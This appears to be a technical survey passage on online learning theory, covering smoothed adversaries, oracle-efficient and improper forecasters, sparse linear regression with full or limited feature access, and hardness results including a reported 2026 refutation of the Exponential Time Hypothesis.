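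With unlimited computation, about d log(1/σ)/ε² rounds are enough for an average regret of ε. No fast method can match this logarithmic dependence on 1/σ. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* proves that any proper forecaster with an oracle needs total time of at least order 1/√σ, up to logarithms. If σ = 10^(−12), log(1/σ) is about 28, while 1/√σ is a million. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any algorithm in this model with running time below order √(d/σ) has regret of at least order √n (d/σ)^(1/4), which is the same dependence on σ as in the regret bound for their one-call method. These lower bounds build on a general limit for optimisation oracles against arbitrary inputs.

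### When nobody knows μ

All these methods sample from μ, which users can rarely specify. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) removes this requirement with R-Cover, an algorithm that repeatedly builds finite covers of F during the game. Its regret for binary classes is of order √(dn/σ), up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't need σ as an input either, but it is not efficient.

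The factor 1/√σ is now unavoidable, even with unlimited computation and even if some function in F fits every outcome. For some class of VC dimension d, the opponent can force at least

√(dn(1 − σ)/σ)/12

mistakes, or n/24 if that is smaller. The logarithmic dependence on σ was thus a benefit of knowing μ, and without that knowledge an efficient forecaster has much less to lose.

*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with nearly optimal regret. In each round, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past outcome and predicts with the function in F that best fits the noisy data. It does not need μ, σ or n as inputs. For binary classes, it makes one oracle call per round and has regret of order d√(n/σ), a factor of √d above the optimal rate. The AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed this form of the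 algorithm.

The real past inputs replace the invented future ones. If two functions agree on nearly all past inputs, a smoothed opponent cannot often find new inputs on which they differ, because it can increase the probability of an unexplored region by a factor of at most 1/σ. When σ = 1, Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) use nearly the same method in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* to prove regret of order √(n log N), up to logarithmic factors, for N binary functions. This answers a question that Lazaric and Munos posed in 2012.

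The table compares the methods for binary classes, leaving out constants and logarithms of n. The last column uses d = 10, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds.

| Forecaster knows | Method | Oracle calls per round | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Random playout | 2 | √(dn) | 3,200 |
| μ and σ | List of patterns | None, but not efficient | √(dn log(1/σ)) | 6,800 |
| μ and σ | Random labels on draws from μ | 1 | √(dn)/σ^(1/4) | 10,000 |
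| μ and σ | Random playout on draws from μ | 2 | √(dn/σ) | 32,000 |
| Neither | R-Cover | None, but not efficient | √(dn/σ) | 32,000 |
| Neither | Gaussian noise | 1 | d√(n/σ) | 100,000 |

For real-valued functions and convex losses with bounded slope, Voitovych and colleagues average t noisy fits in round t, or 50 million fits over 10,000 rounds. If the fat-shattering dimension grows as ε^(−α), the regret is of order n^((2α+1)/(2α+2))/√σ. With α = 1 this is n^(3/4)/√σ, well above the n^(1/2) possible for independent inputs. As with random playout, the curvature of square loss does not improve the guarantee.

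Plain least squares on the past data is a simpler choice for a user who believes that some function in F gives the true mean of every outcome. Blanchard cites a result that, in this case, it works for smoothed inputs and does not require μ, with regret of order √(dn)/σ, up to logarithms, for a class of VC dimension d. With arbitrary outcomes, it can fail even if the input never changes, as in the earlier example with alternating outcomes and two constant functions.

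### Judging whether inputs are smooth

Past data cannot prove that inputs are smooth, because the assumption concerns the distribution in each round and the user sees only one draw from it. The best support for the assumption is a physical source of noise. For example, if a temperature reading lies in a range of 50 degrees and includes random error spread evenly over one degree, then σ is about 1/50 when μ is uniform over the range.

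σ is much smaller when the input contains several readings. With five independent sensors of this kind, 1/σ is 50^5, or about 300 million. When μ is known, the factor that multiplies √(dn) is then about 4.4 with unlimited computation and 130 for the one-call method. For R-Cover it is about 18,000, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic n. Smoothness therefore helps most when the inputs have few dimensions or μ is known.

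However, data can refute a particular choice of μ and σ. Suppose μ describes last year's inputs, and a region chosen in advance contains 0.1% of them. If σ is 0.1, each new input has at most a 1% chance of falling in that region, whatever came before. Among 10,000 new inputs, no more than about 100 should fall there, and 200 would be overwhelming evidence against that choice of μ and σ.

Inputs that follow a fixed schedule can force σ to be very small. If one input is the number of hours since the start, its value in each round is certain, so each value must have probability at least σ under μ. Over 10,000 rounds, σ can be at most 0.0001. If the schedule determines all the inputs, it is better to treat them as known in advance.

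Underestimating σ is safe but increases the regret bound. If the forecaster overestimates σ, it draws too few candidates and the guarantee no longer applies. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest running the method with several guesses of σ and combining the results.

Some distributions violate σ-smoothness only mildly. On [0, 1], the density 1/(2√x) is unbounded near 0, so it is not σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution for any σ. But a set of length r has probability at most √r, which still goes to 0 as the set shrinks. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) calls this weaker property generalised smoothness, and *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) shows that binary classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable under it.

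If the inputs are not smooth even in this sense, regret can grow linearly, as it does for thresholds when the opponent keeps halving the interval. Under square loss, a user can guard against this by treating the smoothed forecaster and the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster as two experts and combining them. The combination loses at most 2 log 2, or about 1.4, more than the better of the two, so it stays close to the best linear function even if the smoothness assumption is wrong.

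## Problems with no efficient forecaster

When no fast forecaster is known for a class, either nobody has found one yet or none can exist. Nobody knows which is true for portfolio selection, for example. To rule out a fast forecaster, a proof must cover every possible forecaster, including improper ones, and most such proofs rely on an unproved assumption about computation.

### Hard to fit but easy to predict

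Competing with the best function in F can be computationally efficient even when finding that function is NP-hard. Sparse linear regression is an example. Let F contain the linear functions of d features that have at most s nonzero weights. *Online Sparse Linear Regression* (Foster, Kale and Karloff, 2016) cites proofs that finding the best such function for given data, even approximately, is NP-hard. Yet the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster competes with every linear function, sparse or not, with regret of order d log n and about d² operations per round. It can do this without identifying the s features that matter because regret depends only on the predictions.

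The argument does work for proper forecasters. If each round uses a row drawn at random from a fixed dataset, and the forecaster's expected average regret is ε, then the functions it used have an average loss on the dataset within ε of the best possible, so at least one of them is nearly optimal. An efficient proper forecaster would therefore solve the fitting problem approximately. An improper forecaster produces only predictions, which need not come from any sparse function.

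### Hardness that carries over

To rule out improper forecasters as well, one needs data that every fast predictor finds hard. The averaging argument for independent data provides the link. Suppose a forecaster's regret is at most p(d) n^(1−δ), where p is a polynomial and δ > 0. Averaging its frozen versions gives a predictor whose expected excess loss is at most p(d)/n^δ. This falls below ε after

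n = (p(d)/ε)^(1/δ)

rounds. With p(d) = d², d = 10, δ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, that is a million rounds. For a fixed δ, the number of rounds is polynomial in d and 1/ε, so if each round is fast, the whole procedure is too. An efficient forecaster with such a bound therefore always yields an efficient learner for random data. If no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn a class from random data, the class has no such forecaster.

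Many proofs use only the forecaster's total loss. They turn a hard yes-or-no problem into random data. If the answer is yes, some function in F fits the data perfectly, and if the answer is no, nobody can predict the data well. Running the forecaster and checking whether its total loss is low therefore solves the problem.

The implication does not hold in reverse, so a fast learner for random data doesn't guarantee that a fast forecaster exists. Hazan and Koren point to a 1990 result by Avrim Blum. He showed that, if certain cryptography is secure, an improper learner can efficiently learn some class from random data, but no learner can efficiently learn that class online.

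### What an optimisation oracle cannot do

Hazan and Koren's own lower bound needs no assumption about NP, because it counts how many experts a learner must examine. Their oracle method needs total time of order √N to reach low average regret with N experts, and the bound shows that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the learner knows nothing about the experts in advance. In one unit of time, the learner can either look up an expert's loss against any action of the opponent or ask the optimisation oracle for the best expert against any list of actions.

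The fast method concentrates on leaders, the experts that have the smallest past loss at some point in the game. By calling the oracle, the learner can find the current leader in every round with almost no computation. If the game has at most √N leaders, the learner can ignore all other experts. If it has more, the learner also draws about √N experts at random, and one of them is probably among the last √N leaders. Competing with that expert keeps regret low until that expert becomes the leader, and from then on the learner has at most √N leaders to track.

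The constants in Hazan and Koren's bound are large. For losses between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 40 N^(1/4) log(Nn)/√n. With a trillion experts, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 6 × 10^14 rounds. Exponential weights needs only about 1,400 rounds, but each takes a trillion updates, for a total of 1.4 × 10^15. The oracle's advantage therefore becomes clear only with even more experts.

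The lower bound comes from a game of √N rounds:

1. Number the experts and divide them into √N blocks of √N experts each.
2. Choose one good expert at random in each block.
3. In round t, the good experts in block t and all later blocks lose 0, and everyone else loses 1.

The good expert in the last block never loses, so the learner must find a good expert early. After round t it learns which expert was good in block t, but that expert loses in every later round. The oracle doesn't help, because the opponent's actions have the same numbers as the experts, and for any list of actions, one of the experts with those numbers is a correct answer. The oracle therefore returns only experts that the learner has already named.

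The learner has to search the blocks by looking up experts one at a time. Finding the good expert in a block with probability p takes at least p√N/2 lookups on average. To get the average regret below 1/2, these probabilities must add up to at least 1/2 across the blocks, so the learner needs at least √N/4 lookups on average, or 250,000 for a trillion experts.

The oracle is far more powerful when the data are random. If the opponent's actions were independent draws from one distribution, about 6,600 draws and a single oracle call would be enough to find, with 99% probability, an expert within 0.1 of the best of the trillion. The number of draws needed grows with log N instead of √N.

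Hazan and Koren also derive a lower bound for non-convex losses that depend on d real parameters. Even with an oracle that can minimise any sum of past losses, the learner needs time of order 2^(d/2), up to a polynomial factor, to reach a target average regret. The published statement sets this target at 1/2, but the proof supports only 1/(2√d), because its losses never exceed 1/√d. Without further structure, a routine that trains neural networks perfectly would therefore not be enough for an efficient online learner.

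These bounds assume that the learner follows one expert in each round. Hazan and Koren adapt the construction to binary classification, where the learner sees an input before it chooses an expert. In that version all the bad experts predict the wrong label, so an improper forecaster could look up a random expert's prediction and predict the opposite, making at most one mistake in expectation over the whole game. The theorem holds for learners that follow an expert, but it does not show that improper forecasters need time √N.

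### Turning offline estimates into online ones

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) considers a forecaster that sees the outcomes only through a sequence of estimates, each fitted by a statistical method to the data so far. The paper proves that some forecaster can predict from these estimates with nearly optimal error, but that in general no efficient forecaster can.

Copying the latest estimate is not enough to forecast well. Suppose F contains 1,000 functions, where f_i is 1 at input i and 0 at every other input. The true function is f_1000, and the inputs are 1 through 999, in order. Before round t, all past outcomes are 0, so f_t fits them perfectly and the statistical method may return it. But f_t predicts 1 at input t, where the true outcome is 0. A forecaster that copies these estimates makes 999 mistakes.

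A forecaster can take a majority vote among all functions that agree with the latest estimate on the past inputs. It then makes at most 9 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining functions. The estimates therefore contain enough information to make few mistakes, but computing the vote means going through every function in F, which takes too long when F is huge.

Conditional density estimation, which estimates the whole probability distribution of the outcome for a given input, is an exception. The paper proves that if an efficient forecaster with full access to the data exists, so does an efficient forecaster that works from offline estimates.

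### Sparse regression with every feature visible

Regret of order d log n is high when there are thousands of features and only a few matter. Running Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth on only the s relevant features would give regret of order s log n, but this requires knowing in advance which features are relevant. *Sparsity regret bounds for individual sequences in online linear regression* (2011) derives bounds that depend on s instead of d, up to logarithms, without requiring that knowledge.

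The simplest way to achieve this is to run a separate forecaster on every subset of s features and combine them as experts. If X is the greatest length of an input restricted to s features, the regret against a sparse function f is at most

λ|f|² + sB² log(1 + nX²/(λs)) + 2B² log(number of subsets)

The last term is the extra regret from not knowing which features matter, and it is at most 2B² s log(ed/s), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. With 1,000 features, s = 5 and B = 1, the bound is only about 60. But there are 8 trillion subsets of five features, each with its own matrix.

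An approach that takes less computation limits the sum of the weights' absolute values to U, instead of limiting the number of nonzero weights. The weight vectors within this limit form an ℓ1 ball, which includes the sparse vectors whose weights are not too large. *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on $\ell^1$-balls* (Gerchinovitz and Yu, 2011) analyses the minimax regret when every feature lies between −X and X. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order UXB√n if d is larger than √n UX/(2B), and of order dB² if d is smaller. With U = X = B = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 50 features.

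Random rounding explains why d has so little effect once it is large. Let f be the best weight vector. Pick feature j with probability |f_j|/U and give it the weight U or −U, according to the sign of f_j. With any remaining probability, pick nothing. The average of m such picks predicts the same as f in expectation, with a squared error of at most U²X²/m. Some average of m picks therefore loses at most nU²X²/m more than f over the whole game. The number of these averages has a logarithm of at most

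m(1 + log(1 + 2d/m))

so exponential weights can treat them as experts. More picks reduce the rounding error but lengthen the list. With 1,000 features, 10,000 rounds and U = X = B = 1, the best m is about 33, which gives a regret of about 640 with the two-point formula. The bound on the size of the list is then 10^73.

EG±, a form of exponentiated gradient, avoids the list by keeping only two weights per feature, one for +U and one for −U. It takes time of order d per round. Gerchinovitz and Yu bound its regret by 3UXB√(2n log(2d)), which is only a logarithmic factor above their lower bound when d is large. They also give a version that does not need X, B or n in advance.

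The table compares the bounds for the same game, assuming that the best function uses five features and that the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1.

| Method | What it stores | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster per subset | 8 trillion 5-by-5 matrices | 107 |
| Exponential weights on rounded vectors | up to 10^73 weights | 640 |
| EG± | 2,000 weights | 1,170 |
| Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, λ = 1,000 | one matrix with a million entries | 3,400 |

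Competing with an ℓ1 ball therefore takes little computation, but the guarantee is about ten times worse than the one for sparse functions. No efficient algorithm is known to close this gap, but the NP-hardness of finding the best sparse function does not rule one out, because an improper forecaster might reach the regret in the first row without finding that function.

### Sparse regression with few features visible

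In some problems, the forecaster can read only a few features of each example. In medical diagnosis, each feature may be the result of a test, and a patient can undergo only a few tests. In each round the forecaster chooses which features to read, predicts, and then learns the outcome. It is compared with the linear functions that use s features and have a weight vector of length at most 1.

Foster, Kale and Karloff prove that, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no polynomial-time forecaster has regret at most p(d) n^(1−δ) for any polynomial p and any δ > 0. The inclusion NP ⊆ BPP would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The result holds even if the forecaster may read D log d times as many features as its rivals use, for any constant D.

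The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few sets as possible. Irit Dinur and David Steurer showed how to turn any logical formula into a Set Cover problem with one of two properties. If some assignment makes the formula true, s sets cover every element exactly once. If none does, even D log(d) s sets leave an element uncovered. Deciding which case holds is NP-hard. Foster and colleagues turn it into a prediction game in which each set is a feature:

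1. In each round, draw an element at random and toss a coin for a sign.
2. Give each feature the value sign/√d if its set contains the element, and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the outcome be sign/√(ds).

Suppose there are four elements and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The first two sets cover each element exactly once, so s = 2. Exactly one of their two features is nonzero in each round, so a linear function with weight 1/√2 on each predicts every outcome perfectly. A forecaster that reads the first and third features instead gets only zeros when element 4 comes up. It then has no information about the sign, so its expected loss in that round is at least 1/(ds) = 1/8.

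If s sets cover every element exactly once, some sparse function has zero loss, so the total loss of a low-regret forecaster is at most its regret. If there is no small cover, the features the forecaster reads miss some element in every round. With m elements, its total expected loss is then at least n/(mds). When n is large enough, though still polynomial in d and m, we can tell which case holds from the forecaster's total loss.

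The proof uses only the predictions' loss, so it also covers improper forecasters. It does depend on features being hidden. If every feature were visible, any nonzero value would reveal the sign and the game would be easy, so the result does not carry over to sparse regression with all features visible.

The hardness result also does not apply to a fixed small s. The hard cases occur when s grows as a power of d, whereas for s = 3 a forecaster can go through all subsets of size 3 in time of order d³. The data in the proof are independent random draws, so assuming random inputs would not be enough to make the problem tractable.

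Low regret is possible with unlimited computation. Foster and colleagues give a method that treats every subset of s features as an expert and reads r ≥ 2 extra features at random. Reading at least two lets the method estimate without bias the products of pairs of features that appear in the square loss. Its regret is of order (d²/r²)√(sn log d).

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret*, improve the factor d²/r² to about d/r. They also prove the first lower bound, which is of order

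√(dn/(s(s + r)))

In the lower-bound construction, every feature agrees with the sign of the outcome slightly more than half the time, and one hidden feature agrees slightly more often than the rest. A forecaster that reads s + r features per round needs about d/((s + r)ε²) rounds to find the hidden feature when its advantage is ε. If ε is small enough that the search lasts the whole game, missing the feature adds about ε/√s to the regret in each round, and summing over all rounds gives the lower bound.

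The √n growth is therefore unavoidable, however much computing the forecaster has, whereas regret grows only as log n when every feature is visible. The upper and lower bounds still differ widely in their other factors. For 20 features, s = 3, r = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 115 and the upper bound is about 3,100, ignoring constants. With no extra features, Cao and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(Nn) log n, where N is the number of subsets. For the same 20 features and s = 3, again ignoring constants, this bound does not improve on always predicting 0 until about 165,000 rounds.

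Efficient methods exist under stronger assumptions. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a true sparse function generates the outcomes, with independent Gaussian noise, and that the compatibility condition holds. This condition ensures that a weight change concentrated on the relevant features always changes the predictions noticeably. Without extra features, the algorithm's regret is about 4√n plus a term of order s²d² log²(dn), which also grows if the smallest true weight is close to zero.

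The earlier method of Shinji Ito and colleagues had a term that grew as d^8. For 20 features, s = 3, a smallest weight of 0.3 and a favourable compatibility constant of 1, the new method reduces this term from about 2 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^12, before multiplying by the squared logarithm. It runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee is still useless for games of realistic length.

With at least three extra features per round, Li and colleagues reduce the growth with n to log² n. This doesn't contradict the √n lower bound, because in Cao and colleagues' construction every feature carries information about the outcome and no sparse function generates the data.

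### Hardness assumptions after October 2026

Many hardness results assume more than P ≠ NP. One such assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cv) on formulas with v variables.

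The exponential time hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that solves 3-SAT on v variables in time 2 to the power of order v log log v/√(log v), apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The strong exponential time hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one.

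A result that assumed either hypothesis is no longer supported, but its conclusion may still be true. Fortnow gives the example of finding k points in a network of n points that are all connected to each other. Trying every group of k points takes time of order n^k, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. No much faster method is known, but the hypothesis no longer rules one out.

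The new algorithms do not affect the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because an efficient forecaster would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Even the stronger claim that forecasters need time exponential in some power of d could rest on a weaker assumption, that 3-SAT takes time 2^(v^c) for some c > 0, even with randomised algorithms. Fortnow notes that the OpenAI result does not come close to refuting a bound of this kind.

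| Result | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of approximate sparse fitting | Efficient proper forecasters for sparse functions | NP ⊄ BPP |
| Blum's class | An efficient forecaster, though random data are easy | Secure cryptography |
| Hazan and Koren | Total time below √N for learners that follow one expert and know the class only through the oracles | Nothing unproved |
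| Foster and colleagues | Regret p(d) n^(1−δ) in polynomial time with few visible features | NP ⊄ BPP |
| Cao and colleagues | Regret below order √n with few visible features, at any speed | Nothing unproved |

The assumption NP ⊄ BPP is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and both are still open.

The refutation does not make any forecaster faster in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.
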